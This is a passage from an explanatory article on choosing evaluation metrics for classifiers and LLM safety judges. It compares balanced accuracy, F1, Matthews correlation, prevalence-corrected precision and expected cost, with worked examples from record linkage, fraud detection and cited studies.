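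The gap in balanced accuracy is 0.06, which is more informative but not conclusive. If the judges' errors were independent, the gap's standard error would be 0.037 and its 95% interval would just include zero. The errors probably overlap, and if A flagged everything that B flagged and more, the standard error would be 0.022 and the interval would exclude zero. Publishing how often the two judges disagreed on each class would settle this.

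Collot and colleagues give another example, in which 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. One judge finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless responses. A stricter judge finds 40 and flags no harmless responses. The stricter judge has the higher accuracy (0.84 against 0.83), but Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is higher (0.6125 against 0.60).

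This gap of 0.0125 is well within sampling error. Its standard error is 0.021 if the judges' errors are independent, and 0.008 in the favourable case where one judge finds everything the other does. A new golden set from the same source could easily reverse the ranking. The example is also not evidence against F1, because the judge with 50 finds has the higher F1, 0.37 to 0.33.

### The simulation with 100,000 scenarios

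To test the scores more broadly, Collot and colleagues simulated the whole process of choosing a judge:

1. Draw five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%.
2. Draw three judges, with each TPR and each FPR chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Let every judge label a sample of each model's responses, and record how many of the ten pairs of models it puts in the right order. The judge with the most correct pairs is the best one.
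4. Score the judges on a simulated golden set, pick the top judge by each score, and check whether it is the best one.

| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

A loss of 0.094 is about one pair in ten. Collot and colleagues write that choosing by accuracy or F1 produces 30% to 50% more ranking error than balanced accuracy, but their own figures imply twice as much error for accuracy and almost three times as much for F1. For the same results, the main text gives a golden set of 800 items and 200 responses per model, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

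Balanced accuracy stayed ahead when the sample sizes and the share of violations in the golden set varied. With violations at 0.5% to 5%, the loss from choosing a judge by accuracy was more than double the loss on roughly balanced golden sets, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labelled items, a larger golden set brought little improvement.

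The order of the four scores is convincing for judges like the simulated ones, but few real candidates are like them. Because the simulation samples TPR and FPR uniformly, half of its judges have a TPR below their FPR, which makes them worse than random. In one scenario out of eight, all three judges are worse than random. Only 13% of the simulated judges have a J at least as high as B's.

Such a mix puts F1 at a particular disadvantage, because F1 can be high for judges that flag nearly everything. On a balanced golden set, a judge that flags 95% of violations and 90% of harmless responses has an F1 of 0.67 and a J of 0.05. A judge that flags 50% of violations and 10% of harmless responses has a lower F1, 0.63, but a much higher J, 0.40. A developer would probably reject the first judge for its 90% false positive rate before calculating any score. Real shortlists are more likely to contain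 similar judges like A and B, and the simulation does not show how often each score would pick the better of two such judges.

### The Matthews correlation

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommend a different score. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the reference labels and the classifier's labels, with positives coded as 1 and negatives as 0. They show how it relates to J:

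MCC = J·√( m(1 − m) / (b(1 − b)) )

Here m is the share of items that are positive and b is the share that the classifier labels positive.

Their main argument is that the Matthews correlation is high only if recall, specificity, precision and the reliability of negative labels are all high. Balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is very low. In one of their examples, a test finds 100 of 101 sick people but gives a positive result for 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. Only 2% of the positive results are correct, but balanced accuracy is 0.97, while the Matthews correlation is 0.14.

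That sensitivity to precision also makes the Matthews correlation depend on the positive ratio. The table shows this for a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the same rates as filter A in the first section.

| Positive ratio | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

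Chicco and colleagues know this, and they advise using J when comparing classifiers on different datasets or when the share of positives in the test set is unrepresentative. Both situations are common with golden sets, so they disagree with Collot and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest.

Macro-F1 also depends on the positive ratio, although it is commonly believed to treat all classes equally. *From Bias and Prevalence to Macro F1, Kappa, and MCC* (Opitz) compares the usual scores and finds that only macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, is unaffected by class sizes. Rescaling the confusion matrix so that both classes have the same size before computing the other scores removes the effect from them too.

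Macro-F1 has the advantage over F1 that it stays the same when the class names are swapped. But Opitz points out that researchers use the name for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages precision and recall across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the golden set with 83 violations, B scores higher with the first formula, 0.71 to 0.68, but A scores higher with the second, 0.719 to 0.712.

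### Telling two models apart

J gives the size of the measured difference between two models, but the noise in that difference also affects whether the judge ranks them correctly. If the judge labels n responses from each model and flags a share of about y, the noise is √(2y(1 − y)/n). When y is below 50%, a judge that flags fewer responses has less noise.

Dividing the measured difference by its noise gives, for two models with similar violation rates near x,

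Δx·√( n / (2x(1 − x)) ) × MCC

Everything before the multiplication sign is what a perfect judge would achieve. The Matthews correlation at the benchmark's positive ratio therefore measures how well a judge separates similar models. To match a perfect judge, an imperfect one needs 1/MCC² times as many responses. For the judge in the table above, that is 1.6 times at 50% violations, 2.6 times at 10%, and 15 times at 1%.

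This changes the conclusion in both examples from Collot and colleagues. At 8.3% violations, A and B have almost the same Matthews correlation (0.427 and 0.423). If each judge labelled 1,000 responses from a model with 8% violations and 1,000 from one with 12%, either would put the models in the right order about 91% of the time. A measures a larger difference, but its false positives add enough noise to cancel that advantage.

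In the example with 200 violations, the stricter judge has the higher Matthews correlation, 0.41 to 0.35. With 1,000 responses each from models that have 20% and 25% violations, it would order them correctly 86% of the time. The judge with the higher balanced accuracy would do so 83% of the time. (These figures treat the measured error rates as exact.)

The claim that J is the theoretically right score for comparing models is therefore only partly true. J works well when judges differ widely, as in the simulation, or when the benchmark is so large that noise hardly matters. When judges are similar, a strict judge's low false positive rate can make up for a lower J, especially if violations are rare. The Matthews correlation accounts for this, but only if developers calculate it from the two error rates and the share of violations they expect in the benchmark. The value from the golden set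 can favour the wrong judge if the golden set has a different share of violations.

### When every flag triggers an action

If a judge's flags are not only counted but also used to send responses to a human reviewer or stop an agent in the middle of a task, developers need to know what share of the flags will be right. They can't get this from balanced accuracy alone.

With 10,000 responses, 100 of them violations, judges A and B would produce these workloads:

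| | Flags to review | Violations found | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 1,512 | 76 | 0.05 |
| Judge B | 802 | 57 | 0.07 |

Choosing A means 710 more reviews to find 19 more violations, or about 37 reviews per additional violation. When the violation rate is 8.3%, each additional violation takes only five more reviews to find. Whether A is worth the extra reviews depends on how expensive a review is and how harmful a missed violation is. No score in this section accounts for either. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision and that some safety teams will care most about recall. They advise looking at the full confusion matrix as well.

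### Correcting the measured rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one:

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978. For judge A, a measured rate of 19.4% becomes (0.194 − 0.145)/0.614 = 8%.

The correction can be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that checks AI agents handling transactions and misses most of their defects. A judge with a recall of 0.2 and no false positives would report a defect rate of 10% when the true rate is 50%. In one of the paper's test settings, the judge flagged nothing, so its output is very weak evidence about the true rate.

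The error rates are themselves estimates, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in them. Lee and colleagues give the resulting uncertainty. If the judge labels so many responses that their number no longer matters, the standard error of the corrected rate is

SE = √( (1 − x)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + x²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ) / J

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless responses and violations in the golden set. For a model with 8% violations, this is 1.8 percentage points with judge A and 1.9 with judge B. Almost as many harmless responses as the golden set contains are needed for this precision, because when x is small, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled negatives for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates there came out below zero.

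The golden set needs human labels anyway, so developers could skip the judge and estimate the violation rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. For a large golden set drawn at random from the benchmark, their condition simplifies to a Matthews correlation above 0.71. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. As the true failure rate approaches that limit, the paper's condition becomes the same one.

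The judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 meets this condition when the share of violations is 50%, but not when it is 10%. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, and none met the condition.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this all-or-nothing choice by starting from the human labels and using the judge only to reduce their noise. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the gain depends on the correlation between judge and human labels, which is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) when the labels are binary. At best, n human labels become worth n/(1 − MCC²). For judges A and B at 8.3% violations, 100 labels would be worth at most about 122. In an example from Arawjo, a squared correlation of 0.42 made 30 human ratings worth 47. The paper by Dorner and colleagues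 also proves that the method can at most double the effective number of labels when the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates.

### Judges that treat models differently

Every comparison so far assumes that a judge has the same error rates on all the models. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation because judges may favour responses from their own or related models. The assumption often goes unchecked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar points in different peer reviews and measured its error rates on pairs that included AI reviews. It then applied the same rates to pairs of human reviews, calling this "a plausible but untested assumption".

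*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the assumption can fail badly. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. A "positive" here is a correct answer. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5.

| Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, biology | Percentage points |
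| --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Mistral Large's raw labels | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one shared pair of error rates | −33.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model | +14.9 |

The raw labels ranked the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made this error much larger because it divided by a small J. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap between them. The results followed the same pattern with the other judge, Gemma 4.

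A golden set that pools both models' answers would give Mistral Large a single balanced accuracy and hide the difference. Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some responses from each model and reporting J separately for each, with confidence intervals. Similar values of J are reassuring but don't guarantee a correct comparison. On mathematics questions, neither judge had a clearly different J for the two models, whose true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Both judges' raw labels still put Qwen 2.5 ahead by about 4 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero.

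## Record linkage and other fields: recomputing published scores at a common positive ratio

Record linkage is the task of finding records that refer to the same person, product or other entity, such as the records of one patient in two hospital databases. A classifier looks at a pair of records and labels it a match (positive) or a non-match (negative). Two databases of 10,000 records each form 100 million pairs, and at most 10,000 of those match if neither database has duplicates. Researchers first select candidate pairs rather than test a classifier on all of them, and how they select the pairs sets the positive ratio.

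Foxcroft, Christen and Antonie (2024), in *Class ratio and its implications for reproducibility and performance in record linkage*, measured how much this affects reported scores. They used six public datasets of product listings, with about 1,100 to 10,000 matching pairs each, and three classifiers: a random forest, a support vector machine and a transformer built on the language model RoBERTa. They randomly dropped non-matches to vary the number of non-matches per match from one to five, separately in the training and test data. For each classifier, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data that had the same ratio as the training data.

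The table gives F1 on the listings for shoes, one of the two hardest datasets.

| Classifier | Trained and tested at 1:1 | Trained and tested at 1:5 | Trained at 1:1, tested at 1:5 | Trained at 1:5, tested at 1:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Transformer | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

F1 was lower at 1:5 than at 1:1 for every classifier on every dataset. The differences are large enough to mislead a reader who compares papers. On listings from Amazon and Google, the random forest scored 0.89 at 1:1 and the transformer scored 0.85 at 1:5, although the transformer scored higher whenever both were tested at the same ratio.

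Foxcroft and colleagues conclude that record linkage papers should report this ratio, because it shifts F1 in a predictable direction and omitting it makes studies harder to reproduce. Papers usually describe the matching pairs but give much less detail about the number and source of the non-matching pairs. Someone who repeats an experiment with more non-matching pairs will get a lower F1 even if they reproduce everything else correctly.

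They also advise using more non-matches in training when the ratio in real use is unknown, because underestimating the imbalance does more harm than overestimating it. Their scores mostly support this. Training at 1:1 and testing at 1:5 lost more F1 than training at 1:5 and testing at 1:1 in 15 of the 18 combinations of classifier and dataset, with each loss measured against training at the test ratio. In the other three, the two losses were within 0.01 of each other.

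An older paper on the same task, *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), prefers F1 to accuracy because "its invariance to true negatives makes it more robust to class imbalance". F1 is more robust than accuracy in this respect, but not robust enough for comparing scores across test sets.

### Recovering the false positive rate from a published score

If a paper reports precision P, recall R and the positive ratio m, a reader can work out what the same classifier would have scored at another ratio. The missing piece is the false positive rate:

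1. A classifier with precision P makes (1 − P)/P false positives for each true positive.
2. On n items it has n·m·R true positives, so it has n·m·R·(1 − P)/P false positives.
3. Dividing by the n·(1 − m) negatives gives the rate:

FPR = [m / (1 − m)] · R(1 − P) / P

4. Recall and this rate go into the usual formulas for precision and F1, together with whatever ratio the reader chooses.

Here are two invented papers that tested classifiers for the same task on different data. Paper A's classifier has the higher published F1 score.

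| | Paper A | Paper B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive ratio | 50% | 5% |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Published F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Recovered FPR | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Precision at 10% positives | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| F1 at 10% positives | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 at 50% positives | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| F1 at 1% positives | 0.15 | 0.35 |

At any common ratio, the order reverses, and A's classifier has the lower precision. Both classifiers find 80% of the positives, but A's wrongly marks three times as large a share of the negatives as positive. Its published precision was high because its test set had few negatives for each positive.

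You can recompute precision without knowing the recall, because the odds P/(1 − P) change in proportion to the odds of a positive, m/(1 − m). Going from 50% positives to 10% divides both odds by nine, so A's precision falls from 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) to 0.50 (even odds).

The formulas can be checked against real data from the record linkage experiment, because Foxcroft and colleagues give precision and recall for one dataset at all 25 combinations of ratios. They label these figures as the Amazon-Google data, but the figures reproduce the F1 scores for the watch listings. The random forest trained and tested at 1:1 had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.90, which implies an FPR of 7.8%. From these values, the formulas predict a precision of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.79 at 1:5, which match the values measured when the same classifier was tested at that ratio.

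### Which ratio to recompute at

Several groups have proposed this correction independently, and they disagree mainly about the reference ratio.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, work on payment fraud, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change tenfold from one day to the next. They define a calibrated precision that multiplies each false positive by a weight:

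calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), with w = m(1 − m₀) / (m₀(1 − m))

Here m₀ is the reference ratio. For paper A and a reference of 10%, w is 9, so each false positive counts as nine and the result is again 0.50. Putting this precision into F1 gives a calibrated F1. An older method randomly discards items until the test set has the desired ratio. On a public credit card dataset with 0.17% fraud, the weighting gave the same value as the older method averaged over 1,000 random draws.

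They choose the reference ratio to suit the purpose. For monitoring a system over time, they suggest the historical average ratio. For comparing two populations, they suggest the ratio in one of them, and for a contract with a client, a ratio both sides agree on. A team about to deploy a system could use the lowest ratio it expects to meet, to see the worst case.

In their own fraud data, the area under the precision-recall curve fell over time, and so did the share of fraud. The area still fell when recomputed at 0.31% fraud, the historical average. The detector was therefore getting worse, which the original scores alone could not show.

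Williams applies the correction to whole precision-recall curves, which moves each point straight up or down. Williams doesn't recommend a particular reference ratio, but describes how Hoiem and colleagues chose one in 2012 for software that detects 20 kinds of object in photographs. Some kinds are much more common than others, so they computed a "normalized precision" for each kind at a standard ratio based on the average over all 20.

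In chemistry, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (*Mind your prevalence!*, 2024) recommend recomputing scores at 50% positives, and extend the idea to every score computed from a confusion matrix. They point out that balanced accuracy is accuracy recomputed at 50%. Their models predict from a molecule's structure whether it is, for example, toxic. In one invented case, a team discards the half of the test molecules that its model isn't suited to. Sensitivity rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.89, but the Matthews correlation drops from 0.52 to 0.38 because the share of positives rises from 60% to 90%. Recomputed at 50%, the correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

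A reference ratio of 50% positives is easy to agree on, but it can favour the wrong classifier when positives are rare. Suppose detector C has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 1%, and detector D has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.1%. C has the higher F1 at 50% positives (0.94 against 0.92), but D has a much higher F1 at 1% positives (0.87 against 0.62).

Siblini and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. They ranked 30 models on each of 21 datasets with less than 5% positives. Ranking the models by F1 recomputed at 50% positives gave an average correlation of only 0.45 with the ranking by ordinary F1, compared with 0.95 when the reference ratio was close to each dataset's own. So the sensible reference ratio is the one at which the classifier will be used. If that ratio is unknown, Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting F1 over the whole range of plausible ratios.

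### Precision gain and recall gain

Flach and Kull choose no reference ratio. They rescale each score so that the test set's own positive ratio counts as zero and a perfect score as one:

precision gain = (P − m) / ((1 − m)·P)

recall gain = (R − m) / ((1 − m)·R)

The same rescaling turns F1 into an F-gain, which is the ordinary average of the two gains. They set the zero point at m because labelling everything positive gives a precision of m, and a classifier with a precision or recall below m has a lower F1 than one that labels everything positive. The scale is harmonic, like F1, and they argue that researchers who want to average F1 scores should average the F-gains and convert the result back to F1.

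Precision gain does solve the comparison problem for precision. Williams shows that it equals 1 − FPR/TPR, which does not contain m. Recall gain has the opposite property. Recall doesn't depend on the ratio, but recall gain does:

recall gain = 1 − [m / (1 − m)] · (1 − TPR) / TPR

F-gain has this dependence too. The table gives the scores for the spam filter from the first section, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1.

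| Positive ratio | F1 | Precision gain | Recall gain | F-gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

F-gain changes much less than F1 here, and in the opposite direction. But when positives are rare, missed positives barely lower it. At 1% positives, a recall of 0.5 still gives a recall gain of 0.99. Siblini and colleagues similarly complain that in fraud data both gains are often close to 1, which leaves little room to tell detectors apart.

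Labelling everything positive gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1, so its F-gain is 0.5 at every positive ratio. On any dataset, a published F1 that converts to an F-gain below 0.5 is therefore worse than labelling everything positive.

### Extrapolating from a few false positives

Recomputing a score at a lower positive ratio magnifies the effect of uncertainty in the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a classifier tested on 500 positives and 500 negatives finds 400 of the positives and makes two false positives. Its precision is 0.995, and the recovered FPR is 0.4%. Because that rate is based on only two false positives, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.11% to 1.45%, a factor of 13.

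The table carries both ends of that interval through the formulas, with recall held at 0.80.

| Positive ratio | Precision, with interval | F1, with interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (as tested) | 0.995 (0.98 to 0.999) | 0.89 (0.88 to 0.89) |
| 10% | 0.96 (0.86 to 0.99) | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.88) |
| 1% | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.88) | 0.73 (0.50 to 0.84) |
| 0.1% | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.42) | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.55) |

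A third false positive would have lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.993 on the original test set, but it would lower the estimate at 1% positives from 0.67 to 0.57. If the classifier had made no false positives, the formula would give a precision of 1.00 at every ratio. The interval would still include FPRs up to 0.76%, however, and an FPR of 0.76% would mean a precision of 0.51 at 1% positives.

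Brabec and colleagues prove a general limit on this uncertainty. Whatever the positive ratio, the range of possible precision is no wider than the larger of two quotients, the margin of error of TPR divided by TPR and the margin of error of FPR divided by FPR. In their example, TPR is 0.60 ± 0.06 and FPR is 0.001 ± 0.0005, so the quotients are 0.1 and 0.5, and the range can be at most 0.5 wide. The actual maximum is 0.31, at about 0.15% positives, where precision could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66. The error in FPR matters, though it is only 0.0005, because it is half of the FPR itself.

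The remedy is more negatives, which are usually easier to collect than positives. Even with 10,000 negatives, an FPR of 0.001 is computed from only ten false positives. Brabec and colleagues measured the harm done by discarding negatives, using an image classifier for agamas, a kind of lizard, on a collection where one image in 1,000 shows one. To estimate the precision-recall curve at 1% positives, they drew 30 random subsets of 5,000 images, each with 1% positives. The resulting curves varied widely around the one computed from the full collection.

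Rounding can add as much uncertainty to a recomputed precision as a small test set. A precision printed as 0.99 could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, which means between about 66 and 199 true positives for each false positive. If the test set was balanced, the precision at 1% positives is between 0.40 and 0.67, even without sampling error.

Recomputing scores at a higher positive ratio is much safer than at a lower one. When a test set has many negatives, its false positive rate is well measured, and any remaining error in that rate matters less at a higher positive ratio. Recall is less certain, because such a test set can have few positives. If paper B had tested 1,000 items, only 50 would be positive, and the interval for its recall of 0.80 would run from 0.67 to 0.89. Even with a recall of 0.67, its F1 at 10% positives would be 0.70, still above paper A's 0.62.

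### When the negatives are of a different kind

The recovery formula relies on the fixed-rates assumption, but blocking, a standard step in record linkage, breaks it. To avoid comparing every pair, researchers keep only pairs that already have something in common, such as a postcode or the first letters of a surname. This mostly removes pairs that no classifier would have linked.

Suppose 1,000 of a million pairs match. A classifier finds 900 of the matches and wrongly links 300 other pairs, all of which contain similar-looking records. Researchers could cut the set to 20,000 pairs in two ways, both of which keep all the matches.

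| | Positive ratio | False positives | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 0.1% | 300 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Non-matches removed at random | 5% | about 6 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Obvious non-matches removed by blocking | 5% | 300 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Random removal keeps the false positive rate at 0.03%, so the formula correctly converts between the top two rows. Blocking raises the rate to 1.6% because it leaves only the hard negatives. Recomputing the blocked result for 0.1% positives would give a precision of 0.05, when the true value is 0.75.

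This example also gives the strongest support for the claim that F1 resists imbalance, because adding pairs that the classifier always rejects leaves F1 unchanged. The claim fails when the added pairs are as difficult as the existing ones, as they were in the experiment by Foxcroft and colleagues. A reader therefore needs to know how a paper's negatives were chosen as well as how many there were.

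### When each paper tunes its own threshold

A recomputed score belongs to a classifier with the threshold and training data that the paper used. Its developers would probably have set it up differently for another ratio. The random forest on the watch listings shows what can go wrong. Treat its results at 1:1 and at 1:5 as if they came from two papers:

| Trained and tested at | Published F1 | Recomputed at 1:1 | Recomputed at 1:5 |
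| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 1:5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Both rows use the same algorithm on the same dataset. The second version appears better by 0.06 at 1:5, and the first appears better by 0.02 at 1:1. Each version scores higher at the ratio it was tuned for. The recomputed scores are correct for these two trained classifiers, since they match what Foxcroft and colleagues measured, but they don't show that either paper has the better algorithm.

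If two papers' classifiers were tuned for very different ratios, it is useful to recompute both sets of scores at each ratio. A classifier that scores higher at both has a real advantage, because one of them is the ratio the other classifier was tuned for. If each scores higher only at its own ratio, the published figures can't show which method is better. A reader would need to choose a new threshold for each classifier, which requires its scores for individual items, or at least the two rates at several thresholds.

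### When a paper omits the ratio

Without m, precision and recall don't determine the false positive rate. Sometimes a reader can still recover m, because accuracy depends on it too. If a paper gives precision, recall and accuracy for the same predictions, then

m = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

For paper B, an accuracy of 0.963 gives a positive share of 0.037/0.733, or 5.0%. If accuracy were rounded to 0.96, the share could be anywhere from 4.8% to 6.1%. If a paper reports F1 and recall (R) but not precision, precision is F1·R / (2R − F1).

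As with the guard models, F1 alone is not enough to recompute scores at a common positive ratio, even when m is known. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, give an example with 300 positives among 1,000 items. One classifier has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, the other has 0.654 and 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. Their false positive rates work out to 1.7% and 21%, so at 5% positives their F1 scores would be 0.66 and 0.31. Christen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall.

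### Should errors be weighted by cost instead?

The approaches so far keep F1 and change only the positive ratio, but the statistician David Hand and the speech researcher Luciana Ferrer object to F1 itself.

Hand's objection started in record linkage. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*, rewrote F1 as a weighted average of recall and precision:

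F1 = p·R + (1 − p)·P, with p = P / (P + R)

The weight p depends on the classifier's own results. At 10% positives, recall has a weight of 0.38 for paper A and 0.49 for paper B, so even at a common ratio F1 weights precision and recall differently for the two papers. Hand argues that the importance of recall should depend on the application and be the same for every classifier being compared.

By itself this isn't decisive, because any harmonic mean can be rewritten as an ordinary average with shifting weights. The objection is stronger when it concerns errors. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that 1 − F1 is the number of errors divided by the number of positives plus the number of items the classifier marks as positive. Of two classifiers with equally many errors, the one that marks more items therefore gets the higher F1. Ferrer's tables include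 three classifiers that each make 90 errors on 1,000 items, 100 of them positive:

| Missed positives | False positives | F1 | Cost if a miss counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 0.69 | 90 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.55 | 135 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.18 | 180 |

Someone who considers a miss worse than a false alarm may well agree with the F1 ranking. Ferrer's point is that such a person should say how much worse, and use that number. The resulting score is the expected cost per item:

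expected cost = c₁·m·(1 − TPR) + c₂·(1 − m)·FPR

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed positive, c₂ is the cost of a false positive, and m is the ratio expected in use, regardless of the ratio in the test set. The normalised cost is the classifier's cost divided by the cost of the better of two trivial rules, marking every item as positive or marking none. A value above 1 means that the classifier is worse than that trivial rule.

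Expected cost and F1 can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. The spam filter from the first section missed 10 of 100 spam messages and wrongly marked 90 ordinary ones. Its F1 of 0.64 is far above the always-positive baseline of 0.18. But if both kinds of error cost the same, its 100 errors cost as much as marking nothing and missing all 100 spam messages, so its normalised cost is 1. If a missed spam message costs twice as much as a wrongly marked ordinary one, the normalised cost is 0.55 and the filter is worth having.

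On 10,000 items with 1% positives, detector C misses 10 positives and raises 99 false alarms, while detector D misses 15 and raises about 10. D's F1 is much higher, 0.87 to 0.62, but C is still the better choice if a missed positive does more than about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible when screening for a disease and unlikely when filtering spam.

Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost is better than F1 and the Matthews correlation for any application. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, instead ask researchers to match the measure to the problem, and they criticise choosing a measure because others in the field use it.

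Recomputing F1 at a common ratio is worthwhile for someone reading published papers, though Ferrer writes that "it is not worth the trouble", given the other faults of the score. Most papers report F1, and researchers rarely know what an error will cost in somebody else's application. Recomputing removes at least one known distortion. It uses the true positive rate, the recovered false positive rate and a chosen ratio, so a reader who also knows the costs of errors can use the same three values to compute expected cost instead.

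### What a paper should publish

A reader can do all these calculations with the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives for each test set, at the threshold the paper used. For paper B, with 1,000 items, these would be 40, 27, 10 and 923. They are enough to compute the positive ratio, both error rates with their intervals, F1 at any ratio and the expected cost for any pair of costs, without rounding errors.

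Readers can't tell from the counts whether the rates would carry over to other data. To judge that, they need the paper to report how the negatives were selected, including any blocking or filtering, the positive ratio in the training data, and which data was used to set the threshold. If the paper also includes each item's score and reference label, readers can choose a threshold that suits their own positive ratio and how much each type of error matters to them.
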